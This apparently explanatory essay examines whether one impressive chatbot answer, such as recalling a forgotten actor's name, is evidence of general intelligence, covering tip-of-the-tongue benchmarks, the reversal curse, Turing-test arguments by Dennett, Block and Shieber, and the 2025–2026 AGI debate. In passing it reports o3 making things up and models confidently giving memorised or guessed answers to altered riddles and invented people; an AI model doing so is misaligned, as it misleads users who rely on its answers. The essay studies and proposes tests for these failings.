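The overview gives no separate score for celebrities. According to the overview, the requests written by the NIST participants included a larger share of easy ones, on which even the median system scored almost perfectly. Some of the 53 celebrity requests may be among them. He and colleagues don't report how often systems found the right person either. They ranked 40 search systems on language-model-written requests about people and on 70 real requests from Reddit, then checked whether the two rankings matched. Agreement was moderate, between 0.57 and 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. So the artificial requests are somewhat useful for comparing systems, but the result doesn't show how hard celebrities are to identify.

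Contamination is also hard to rule out. Apart from the organisers, who submitted baselines, only two groups could say that none of their submissions used models trained on the test data. Arguello and colleagues blame the lack of information about what the language models were trained on. A model would be contaminated if its training data included the test's description of O'Connell along with his name, but not merely because it included his Wikipedia article, since the model has to learn about him somewhere. The 172 film requests carry an obvious risk of contamination because they came from a public website where people also post the answers.

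Unlike TREC, the benchmark Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections (BLUR) compared AI systems with people on the same requests. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that people solved 98% of its complex requests and the AI systems about 56%. Those systems were models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are old by late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed a great deal since.

### How language models get from a description to a name

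A chatbot without a search tool has to produce the name from what it learned in training, and language models had an odd weakness at this. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent from each pair and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They asked each question ten times and counted one correct answer as a success, so the 33% overstates how often GPT-4 answered correctly.

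The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had seen fewer texts that mentioned the parent first. Their test couldn't confirm this, because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI might have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals. The result also seemed to depend on the wording of the question. But older models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

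For a cleaner test, Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 on facts about them, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could give the name from the description 97% of the time. When they put the name first, it never could, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

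The celebrity-name test also requires producing a name from a description. Many texts about people put the name first, as encyclopedia articles usually do. This may not matter for a star, because so much has been written about stars in both orders. A model might have more trouble with someone who appears in only a few texts, even if it can answer questions about that person when given the name.

Later experiments showed that the models had learned more than they could produce. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six models on similar invented facts, with each name placed before its description. Given a description, the models almost never produced the right name, scoring between 0.3% and 3.9%. But when choosing from four names, they were right 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This looks a lot like a person recognising a name they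 can't recall.

The models stop resembling people when the training sentences put the description first. They could produce the right name about 85% to 94% of the time, but were little or no better than chance at choosing it from four options. A person who can recall a name almost always recognises it. Lin and colleagues think the models answer multiple-choice questions by starting from the names in the options and trying to recall facts about them, which doesn't work if they learned the facts only with the description first. So a model that passes one version of the celebrity test may fail another version that people would find easier.

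Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found two ways around the problem. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on Berglund's invented celebrities. After ordinary training on the facts, the model almost never ranked the right name above three wrong ones. When they put all the facts into the prompt instead, it was nearly perfect. It did about as well when they had a language model write out inferences from the facts, including reversals, and added those to the training data.

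They also found that training alone worked a little better when a fact belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, perhaps because the model could reach the answer by another route. Facts about real celebrities are more connected in this way than the single facts given for invented ones. A chatbot with a search tool has a further advantage because the search puts the relevant text into its prompt, and models can easily reverse a fact that appears there. All these experiments used models released by 2024, so they can't show how often a late-2026 chatbot would fail this way.

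In a November 2026 preprint, Cárdenas Piepereit gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects and looked for the objects' names in the models' internal states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The states after a description resembled those the object's name produced. Cárdenas Piepereit ranked the right name against ten others by this resemblance, scoring 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on. At each model's best layer, the average score was between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with 0.27 for chance. Copying the states into a different prompt also made the model more likely to produce the right name.

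Sometimes a model couldn't name an object but could still pick out the right description of it. The copied states helped less in producing the name then than when naming succeeded, but the resemblance didn't differ significantly between the two cases. So some information about the name seems to be present even when the model can't produce it.

The evidence is thin, though. A third method, which gets the model to describe its own internal state, did little or no better than chance. The most impressive results came from copying the states for the whole description, which is close to giving the model the description again. The study has a single author, and AI agents wrote the test items, ran the experiments and drafted the text. It also used objects rather than people, which may matter a good deal because a description of a teapot is much more closely related to the word "teapot" than a description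 of an actor is to the name "Jerry O'Connell". Cárdenas Piepereit uses the tip-of-the-tongue state only as an analogy and doesn't claim that the models experience anything like it.

### What a pass shows

A system that names O'Connell from the description has handled doubt, an exclusion and very loose wording. This is reasonable evidence that it does more than match keywords, since the keyword baseline did badly on such requests. If it keeps succeeding with new descriptions, it has a skill that many people would find useful.

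But the search systems at TREC, which only rank articles, have a fair amount of the same skill. Even a system without general ability is therefore quite likely to give the correct name, which keeps the likelihood ratio low. The task mostly requires wide knowledge of famous people, which language models get from their training data.

Failing this test is even weaker evidence about general intelligence than passing it. The user is generally intelligent and has just failed, so it would be strange to conclude that a machine lacks general intelligence because it failed too. The reversal experiments also show that a system may fail to produce a name even though it has learned the relevant fact and could pick the name from a list.

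### A fairer version of the test

The test could still be a good measure of the narrower skill. Its designers would mainly need to choose the people more carefully, decide the right answers in advance, and stop rewarding systems for guessing.

The informal test favours stars, because theirs are the names users are most likely to have forgotten and to recognise again. The picture method has a similar bias, because He and colleagues chose people only from the most-viewed 20% of Wikipedia pages so that participants would recognise them. A fairer test would include people whose pages get far fewer views, such as regional politicians and supporting actors, and report the results for each level of fame separately. The testers would need to find writers who know these people, perhaps through fan clubs or local newspapers.

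They should also use more than one language. In *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 5,000 requests each in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, a tenth of them about people. They also took their subjects from the most-viewed 20% of pages, so using their collection would widen the range of countries more than the range of fame.

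The descriptions should come from people who can't recall the name, and the testers should keep them private until the test is over. To measure how well a system handles false memories, the testers could write a second version of each description with one false detail. In the O'Connell request, for example, they could say the talk show is the one with Whoopi Goldberg. Someone who knows the right answer would have to check that the description still fits O'Connell better than anyone else. The testers could then compare the system's success rates on the two versions.

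Some of the descriptions should be of people who don't exist, such as an actor who played a lighthouse keeper in a 1990s hospital drama and later opened a chain of bakeries. The right response is to say that nobody seems to fit. A system that gives a name anyway has made a mistake that users of the informal test could easily miss. The testers would have to check each invented description carefully, because a real person might happen to match it.

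The scoring should penalize a wrong name more than declining to answer. A simple rule is to give one point for a right name, zero for declining, and minus one for a wrong name. Suppose two systems are tested on 100 descriptions of real people and 50 of invented ones. The first always gives a name, and the second declines when its confidence is low.

| | Always gives a name | Declines when unsure |
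|---|---|---|
| Right names | 70 | 55 |
| Wrong names for real people | 30 | 5 |
| Names given for invented people | 50 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 85 |
| Share of real people named correctly | 70% | 55% |
| Score | −10 | 45 |

The first system names more people correctly, but a user can trust the second one much more. The size of the penalty determines how sure a system should be before it answers. If the penalty for a wrong name is c points and the system's chance of being right is p, a guess gains p − c(1 − p) points on average. That is positive only if p is more than c/(1 + c). The system should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure if it is three. The testers should tell the system the scoring rule in advance, as they would tell a person.

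Testers should run the test on every system twice, first with web search off and then with it on. The first run measures what the system can recall from training. The second measures how well it can find and check a name, which is closer to what most users want. A system that does much better with search may lack information about obscure people, or it may have the information but be unable to get from the description to the name. Testers can distinguish these cases by giving the system the names and asking for the descriptions.

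The testers should also ask for each name several times, in fresh conversations, and report every result. Results may vary even when the random choice of words is switched off. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues switched it off for their query rewriter and ran it three times on the same 100 requests. The first search found the right article for 71, 70 and 75 of them.

Even with repetition, the test needs a large number of people for the system to name. If a system names half of the 50 people at one level of fame, the margin of error for that level is about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 400 people. TREC's 53 celebrities would be too few to distinguish two systems unless one was much better.

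Real requests often take several turns, as He and colleagues point out, and a good helper might ask whether the talk show was on in the morning or the evening. Allowing such questions would make the test more realistic, but a tester who knows the answer could easily give it away. One solution is to have the original writer answer the questions before seeing the Wikipedia page, when they still can't recall the name and are less likely to give a hint.

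## Whether one hard question can stand for many abilities

The celebrity question is poor evidence of general intelligence because a system without general ability has a good chance of passing it. A harder question might be better evidence. Oral examiners, for example, ask a few searching questions and, if the answers are good, assume that the student could have answered many others. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) points out that Alan Turing compared his test to an oral exam when he proposed testing machines by conversation in 1950. Turing thought an oral exam could show whether a student really understood something or had learnt it "parrot fashion".

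A tester who judges a machine's general intelligence by one hard question makes two assumptions, either of which could be false. The first is that a good answer comes from understanding and not from a stored reply or a trick. The second is that a system which understands one thing can do many others.

### Dennett's argument for a short test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. It may seem odd that a chat could reveal whether a machine can plan, learn or solve problems. Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, an essay that the philosopher Daniel Dennett first published in 1985, defends the idea. His argument goes roughly like this:

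1. Nobody can answer certain questions sensibly without wide knowledge of the world and some understanding of it.
2. A judge who may ask about anything can ask such questions, and a machine's designers can't prepare for all of them.
3. So a machine that keeps giving sensible answers almost certainly has that knowledge and understanding.
4. A machine with that knowledge and understanding could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

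Dennett's **quick-probe assumption** is that anything that passes the Turing test could also do many other things that require intelligence. If it is true, a judge can learn nearly as much from a short interrogation as from a very long one.

Part of the idea is older than computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Descartes thought no machine could give a meaningful verbal answer to whatever anyone said to it, and he would probably have agreed that only thinking things can.

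Dennett illustrated the assumption with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a random day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat pike dumplings for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, and a great city might lack one of them. But a city that has them all will usually also have good theatres, libraries and hospitals that the visitor never checks, because these depend on much the same size and wealth.

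He took his example of a revealing question from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the sentence "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence", most readers take "they" to mean the group. If "feared" replaces "advocated", most readers take it to mean the committee. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be using what they know about committees, demonstrations and the reasons officials refuse permits.

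This example is less convincing now. Researchers later made a test of 273 questions of this type, and *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019) reported that a language model trained for the purpose got about 90% of them right, yet hardly anyone thought that model was generally intelligent. Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that such models were partly exploiting accidental clues in the questions. For example, if "advocated violence" appears near "group" more often than near "committee" in ordinary text, a model could choose the group from that pattern alone, without using any knowledge of why permits are refused.

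Dennett's first premise may still be true of some questions. But a tester can't identify them by how much knowledge a person would use to answer, because a machine may have a shortcut that no person would think of.

In *Peeking Behind the Screen*, French thought "subcognitive" questions would be harder to get around. They draw on associations people build up over a lifetime, mostly without noticing. A judge might ask whether "Blundock" would be a better name for a perfume or a brand of cement. French claimed that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test unless it had experienced the world as people do.

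His claim looks less safe now that language models learn from enormous amounts of text written by people who have those associations. The questions also don't help much in deciding whether a machine is intelligent, because they are good at detecting humans and an intelligent system with a very different history might fail them.

### Restricted tests and generous judges

Dennett was confident only in a test that lets the judge ask anything. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary of his essay for an early internet forum, lists among the essay's conclusions that the unrestricted test is strong enough if judges use it well, but that "cheapened versions" of it are everywhere.

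Dennett discussed CYRUS, a restricted system that Janet Kolodner wrote at Yale to answer questions about Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. CYRUS could answer thousands of questions about Vance's travels and meetings, and a short demonstration was impressive. When Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, it couldn't answer yes or no, although it handled many closely related questions well.

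A restricted subject weakens the argument because the designers know roughly what the judges will ask. The test for great cities has the same weakness once city officials have heard of it. Dennett imagined a small town that hires some musicians, a few basketball players and a chef, and rents a cheap Rembrandt. The town passes the test, but the visitor's guesses about its theatres and hospitals are all wrong.

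*The flawed Turing test* makes a similar point with the example of a school inspector. The inspector asks pupils a few difficult questions and gets excellent answers, then discovers that they have studied only eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas. The essay also imagines a machine built to track rats across a city by a designer who had never heard of the Turing test. If that machine passed the test, its pass would be far stronger evidence of intelligence than a pass by a machine built for the test. Today's chatbots are more like the pupils, since their developers train them to hold good conversations and do well on familiar types of question.

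A generous judge can also spoil the test. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives the example of ELIZA, a very simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for key words, so if a user types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when the user thinks of their father. If it finds no key word, it can return to an earlier remark or use a stock reply. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. But people who set out to explore its limits usually found them quickly.

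Rapaport uses Dennett's later distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" to explain why people disagree about language models. An ordinary user in a friendly conversation notices nothing wrong and takes the system to be intelligent. An expert who probes aggressively looks for whatever the system lacks and may find it, though this can take time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model GPT-4-Turbo for the person.

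The user who had forgotten an actor's name was having a friendly conversation. People who want help have no reason to look for a question the chatbot would fail, so they rarely conduct the kind of interrogation Dennett defended.

### Block's machine that stores every conversation

Block argued that even the most suspicious judge couldn't prove a machine intelligent from its answers. Judges may be gullible, or prejudiced against anything that sounds mechanical, so he left them out and considered the hardest case for his argument, a machine that can reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He then described a machine that can do this but has no intelligence.

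A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might base them on what one person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

The machine is simple. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is over.

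This machine would give a sensible reply to the parade-permit question and to any other. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games may be brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

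Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He rules out only certain processes, such as looking up replies in a list, and doesn't require the process to be like a human's. If Martians behaved just as we do but their minds worked quite differently, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, finds the fault in the machine's use of language rather than its internal workings.

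The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block works through the numbers himself. He starts with an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour:

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations

That is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. He thinks he has described such a machine without contradiction.

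### Shieber's reply

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that Block is right in principle. But he asks what judges could conclude about machines that can actually exist. He argues that judges have no practical reason to want a logical proof if the chance of error is small enough.

He first considers how a judge can get from a sample of answers to a general capacity. Suppose someone throws darts at random at a black dartboard with a red patch, and 75 out of 100 land in the red. The patch very probably covers more than half of the board. In the same way, a judge can draw conversational openings at random from all the possible ones and count the sensible replies. Suppose a system counts as having a general capacity if it would reply sensibly to more than half of all possible openings, and passes the test if it does so for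 more than three quarters of the sample. Then, for a sample of k openings:

chance that a system without the capacity passes < e^(−k/16)

With 100 openings, the chance is less than about 1 in 500. With 300, it is less than 1 in 100 million. But if the judge asks only one question, the formula only limits the chance to 94%. The formula also assumes that the judge draws the openings at random from everything that anyone could say. Questions that someone happened to need answered, or that a tester chose because they looked hard, aren't random draws.

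Shieber then works out how long a conversation Block's machine could survive. English carries about one bit of information per letter, or five bits per word. A conversation with n bits of input can therefore go in about 2^n different ways, and the machine needs a stored reply for each of them. If it can store S bits, the longest conversation it can cover is:

n = log₂ S

He sets a generous upper limit on S, the machine's storage capacity, by supposing that the machine fills the whole universe and stores one bit in every cube with sides of about 10^−35 metres, a scale below which physicists think nothing can store information. That gives about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. The logarithm of this number is less than 700 bits, or about 140 words, so even the largest machine that could exist would run out of stored replies in under a minute of normal speech.

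Mistakes in the physics hardly matter, because each extra word multiplies the number of possible conversations by 32. If the universe could store a trillion times as much as Shieber assumed, the machine could handle conversations only about eight words longer.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowers the limit from about 37 seconds to 27 by accounting for the speed of light. A machine that filled the universe would take billions of years to fetch a reply from its far side, so a machine that replies during the conversation must be much smaller. In calculations published with the paper, Shieber also considers a store with a radius of one mile that packs a trillion bits into each cubic centimetre, which would hold enough for less than six seconds of conversation.

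Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, so that his machine could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that, under current physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter is divided.

### What a single question can't rule out

Shieber grants Block's point about the concept of intelligence, but argues that after a long conversation on any subject the judge likes, nobody needs to worry that the machine is looking up every reply. He says he hasn't shown that passing the Turing test is enough for intelligence, only that this objection to the test fails.

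His calculation also applies only to a machine that has stored everything. Block pointed out that ordinary people misread sentences, get bored and change the subject, and he thought a machine might match them with a fairly small number of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) excludes that machine, arguing that the lookup program must be exhaustive and can't depend on some vaguely imagined set of tricks. That rule seems fair for a thought experiment, but a tester can't adopt it because a real system may well combine some stored answers, tricks and understanding.

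Shieber's reply does not support relying on a single question. Storing Block's list of conversations is impossible only because the judge could say so many different things, and the answer to one question, however deep, fits on an index card. A language model is far too small to contain that list, but it could easily have learned the answer to one famous riddle or exam question during training.

People who only read a conversation learn even less from it than a judge who chose the questions freely, because they can't tell whether the questioner kept to subjects that the system was known to handle well. Shieber calls a conversation staged in this way a "cooked demo" and says that such demos have made many researchers in his field sceptical of published transcripts. He thinks the only sure remedy is to question the system yourself.

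### How abilities go together in people

Even if a tester has ruled out stored answers and tricks, and is satisfied that a system understood a hard question about contract law, the system might not be able to plan a journey or follow the rules of an unfamiliar game. Dennett assumes that it could do such things. Whether he is right depends on how strongly these abilities are correlated, and neither Block's machine nor Shieber's argument from physics bears on that.

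In people, different mental abilities go together fairly well. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and were also somewhat better at telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, called the **positive manifold**, in almost every varied set of mental tests. They still disagree about the cause. Spearman thought all the tests drew on a single general ability. Others think each test uses several mental processes, some of which are shared with other tests, or that skills help one another develop during childhood.

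Whatever its cause, the pattern lets an examiner use scores on one test to predict scores on another. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would mean that scores on one perfectly predict scores on the other and 0 that they don't predict them at all. Take people who did better than about 98% of others on the first test. If scores follow the usual bell curve, their average score on the second test will be higher than about 84% of people's scores. The prediction is useful but loose, since about one in eight of them will score below average on the second test.

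A single question predicts less than a whole test because luck and odd bits of knowledge affect it more. One correct answer to a hard question is therefore limited evidence of wide ability even when a person gives it, and employers and universities usually ask for more evidence.

Examiners also rely on people largely agreeing about which questions are hard. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, so nobody checks. This regularity is different from the positive manifold, because a system could be better than its rivals at everything and still fail at things that every ten-year-old can do.

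### How abilities go together in language models

Language models show a positive manifold too. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of the pattern. Larger models scored higher on this factor, though each increase in size brought a smaller gain. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects something like intelligence or is closer to what students gain from being taught.

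Newer results are similar. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research group Epoch AI analysed models' scores on a wide range of benchmarks. The main difference between models was that some were better at nearly everything. The next largest difference separated models that were relatively good at carrying out tasks with tools from those that were relatively good at mathematics and vision. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first group, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

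A model's answer to one hard question is some evidence of how well it will answer others. If one model solves a difficult problem and another can't, it is reasonable to guess that the first will also do better in other subjects.

But the correlations could arise without a general ability like a person's. Among children aged 4 to 16, those with bigger feet tend to be better at arithmetic because they tend to be older. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to have had more training of every kind. Their developers also try to improve scores on many benchmarks at once, which would produce positive correlations between the scores even if training on one subject didn't help with any other. Epoch raises this possibility and can't rule it out from scores alone.

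Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show that any one model's abilities are even. These invented scores show why:

| | Advanced mathematics | Legal questions | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 45% | 10% |
| Model B | 65% | 70% | 20% |
| Model C | 90% | 95% | 30% |
| Typical adult | 10% | 25% | 90% |

Across the three models, the correlation between any two columns is exactly 1, so someone who knows that Model C is the best of them at mathematics can correctly predict that it is also the best at riddles. But ranking first among the three doesn't make Model C good at riddles. The typical adult does three times as well at them, despite doing far worse than any of the models at mathematics.

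This happens because a correlation describes how the models differ from one another, not how well they do as a group. If every model's riddle score fell by another ten points, the correlations would stay the same. A user who has seen one impressive answer usually wants to know how well this model does another task compared with a person. To find out, someone has to give that task to both the model and some people.

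### How people generalise from one answer

People still make these predictions, and Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants saw a question, learned whether a person or a language model had answered it correctly, and then said whether they expected the same person or model to answer another question correctly. The researchers collected about 19,000 of these judgements, covering 79 tasks from two large collections of test questions.

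The judgements followed patterns that a computer model could predict, so people seem to share a sense of which abilities go together. This sense worked quite well when participants were predicting another person's answers, but much less well when they were predicting a language model's.

Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well various models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, GPT-4, the most capable model, could do worse than smaller ones.

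The likely reason is that success changes what people delegate. Suppose a user hands over a question only when at least 90% sure the model will answer it correctly. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so the user trusts it with very few questions, and it gets most of those right. A stronger model answers several hard questions correctly, so the user trusts it with others that would be easy for a person with the same record, and it fails some of them. The user's predictions are therefore less accurate for the stronger model, even though it can answer more questions.

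The models in the study are old now, and many people have since had years of practice with chatbots. Someone who uses a chatbot every day probably learns some of its weak points, but that knowledge may not last because each new model has somewhat different ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge an AI system's performance by how hard the task is for humans. They take success at a task people find difficult as a sign that the system is very capable in general, and failure at an easy one as a sign that it is poor in general. These inferences would often be right about a person, but in experiments with an AI system they distorted people's expectations and sometimes led to bad choices about using it.

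In a related field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux studied people who were considering a chatbot for parenting advice. Some of its answers were equally unhelpful but differed in how far they were from what a person would say. The less humanlike answers reduced people's trust more and made them less likely to use the chatbot again, although they were no more informative about its quality.

These results would explain why the actor's name impressed the user so much. If the chatbot had then miscounted the letters in the name, the user might have decided it was stupid.

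### The jagged profile and the surgeon riddle

Researchers say a system has a **jagged profile** if it excels at some tasks and fails at others that people find easier. A well-known example is o3, OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model in April 2025. It could draw up a business plan and build a website to go with it from a single request, and it could often work out where a photograph was taken, but it got a very easy riddle wrong.

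In the original riddle, a father and son are in a car accident and the father dies. At the hospital the surgeon looks at the boy and says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." This is possible because the surgeon is the boy's mother. The altered version leaves out the father. A boy has been in a car accident, and the surgeon sees him and says, "I can operate on this boy!" The riddle still asks how this is possible, but there is no puzzle, because operating on people is a surgeon's job. On its first attempt, o3 confidently answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

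The original riddle appears in many texts, so it was almost certainly in o3's training data many times. The altered version looks very similar, and o3 gave the answer to the original. People who know that o3 could write a business plan wouldn't expect this mistake, because a person who can write a business plan can also notice that a question has no puzzle in it.

However, the mistake is not clear-cut. Several people who read the altered riddle assumed that "can" was a typing error for "can't", and so made the same mistake as o3. Language models routinely read past misspellings and missing words, and users generally want them to. Perhaps o3 also treated "can" as a typing error and answered the usual riddle. Even so, a better answer would have mentioned that the riddle as written has no puzzle, and asked whether the user meant the usual version.

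A tester could separate these explanations by telling the system beforehand that the wording is exact. If it still answers that the surgeon is the mother, it has probably missed the change. If it now gives the right answer, it can read the question accurately but doesn't always do so without a warning. That would still be a weakness, because users don't know when to give the warning.

Newer models may well get this riddle right, but that could be because the altered version, which has been public since 2025, was in their training data. A better check would mix dozens of well-known riddles with versions changed slightly so that the answer is different. A system that has only learned to avoid the well-known answers would then get the originals wrong.

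Defenders of today's systems reply that human ability is uneven too. A brilliant mathematician may be bad at remembering faces, and most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. People also fall for questions that resemble familiar ones. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many university students say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People would look very uneven if a language model set the standard, because they do arithmetic slowly and usually speak only one or two languages.

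People's abilities are uneven too, so a system's uneven abilities aren't enough to show that it isn't AGI. This is a weaker defence of judging a system from one impressive answer. We know from lifelong experience roughly how uneven people's abilities are. A doctor may be bad at chess, but she can tell whether a short question contains a puzzle. Nobody has comparable experience with machines, and their weaknesses are often in places where we wouldn't think to look. So even if a person and a machine had the same overall ability, we could infer more about the person from one good answer.

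Testers could narrow this gap by finding out which abilities go together in machines. They might learn, for example, that models which notice altered riddles also tend to notice changed clauses in contracts, and that skill at mathematics predicts neither. They could then choose questions whose answers predict a lot about a machine, even if the questions looked trivial to a person. But they would have to repeat the work for each new generation of models, because a change in training could break these correlations.

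## Whether many impressive answers add up to general intelligence

If one answer predicts little about a machine's other abilities, the obvious next step is to ask it about many different things. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had praised o1, did this informally with o3. On the day OpenAI released it in April 2025, he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He dismissed benchmarks and told readers to ask o3 lots of questions, then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

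A day later, Cowen suggested three questions for o3 in Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI*: why the novelist Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why the painter David Burliuk's early works cost more than his late ones, and how Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought even human experts would struggle to do as well, and he had talked to the person at the centre of the Burliuk market. He conceded that o3 made mistakes and could be tricked, typically with questions that humans find simple. He didn't mind if people refused to call it AGI, but he insisted that it easily beat humans "on a vast array of topics and methods".

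Cowen's case depends on that claim about breadth, which three questions can't establish. The questions are also rather alike, since each asks for an explanation of something in culture or economics. A system that has read widely and writes well could give good answers to all of them. None has a settled answer, so a reader has to trust his judgement of the replies.

Marcus replied in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* that Cowen had ignored the published definitions of AGI and never explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models hadn't. He also cited Colin Fraser, another sceptic, who had found that o3 got only about 87% of a set of addition problems right, and the company Transluce, which had found many cases of o3 making things up.

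Marcus is right about the definitions. The failures are a weaker objection, because Cowen had already admitted that o3 gets some simple questions wrong. The two mostly disagree about how much those failures matter. Cowen was counting the subjects in which o3 beats people, while Marcus wanted a system that people can rely on from one problem to the next.

Another critic, in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, called o3's low score on the harder successor to Chollet's pattern puzzles "conclusive disconfirmation" of Cowen's claim. The same post denies that a human-level score would be evidence of general intelligence. Both can't be right. If failing a test makes general intelligence less likely, passing it must make it at least slightly more likely. (Later models have done far better on those puzzles.)

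In *AGI, really?* (2025), on his blog New Savanna, Bill Benzon was willing to believe that o3's performance was spectacular. He cared less about the AGI label than about how such systems work, which he said nobody yet understood. He also predicted that no machine would make profound discoveries until it was comfortable with the physical world, because the deepest scientists and mathematicians often rely on physical intuition. He admitted that he couldn't quite say why he believed this, but a machine that made such discoveries before then would prove him wrong.

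Ethan Mollick, a business professor, took a position between Cowen's and Marcus's. He called o3 a possible "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but so unreliable that experts often have to work out where it can be trusted (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### The argument in Nature

Four academics made a more careful case in Nature in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist. Their argument goes roughly like this:

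1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence means enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and people set the standard for "enough". Breadth covers fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them.
3. It doesn't require perfect answers or mastery of every field, since no person has either. Nor does it require a mind that works like a human one.
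4. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and we should judge machines in the same way. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
5. The best language models hold adequate conversations, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads, solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about practical and creative matters.
6. That is more evidence than we usually ask for before crediting a person with general intelligence.
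7. So the best language models have general intelligence.

Chen and his co-authors call this evidence a cascade because it comes in increasingly demanding tiers. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the tiers as conversation, expert performance and revolutionary discovery. Chen and his co-authors think the models have reached the first two, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third because few humans reach it. For conversation, a March 2025 study found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

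They also answer a series of objections, several of which appear in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the comment on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. One objection is that language models have no bodies. The authors reply that we would call an alien intelligent if it talked to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. In the discussion below the post, Will Conner objected that Hawking had a body and acted in the world. He thought bodies might matter because they let a creature respond to feedback from its surroundings, a point the authors don't address.

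The paper answers the objection that models have no goals of their own by arguing that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even though it spoke only when consulted. It answers the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories and often assert them confidently. Another commenter replied that a philosophy professor can usually say which parts of an answer are shaky, whereas a language model's errors are much harder to predict. This distinction is sensible, and testers can measure it by asking people and models how confident they are in each answer.

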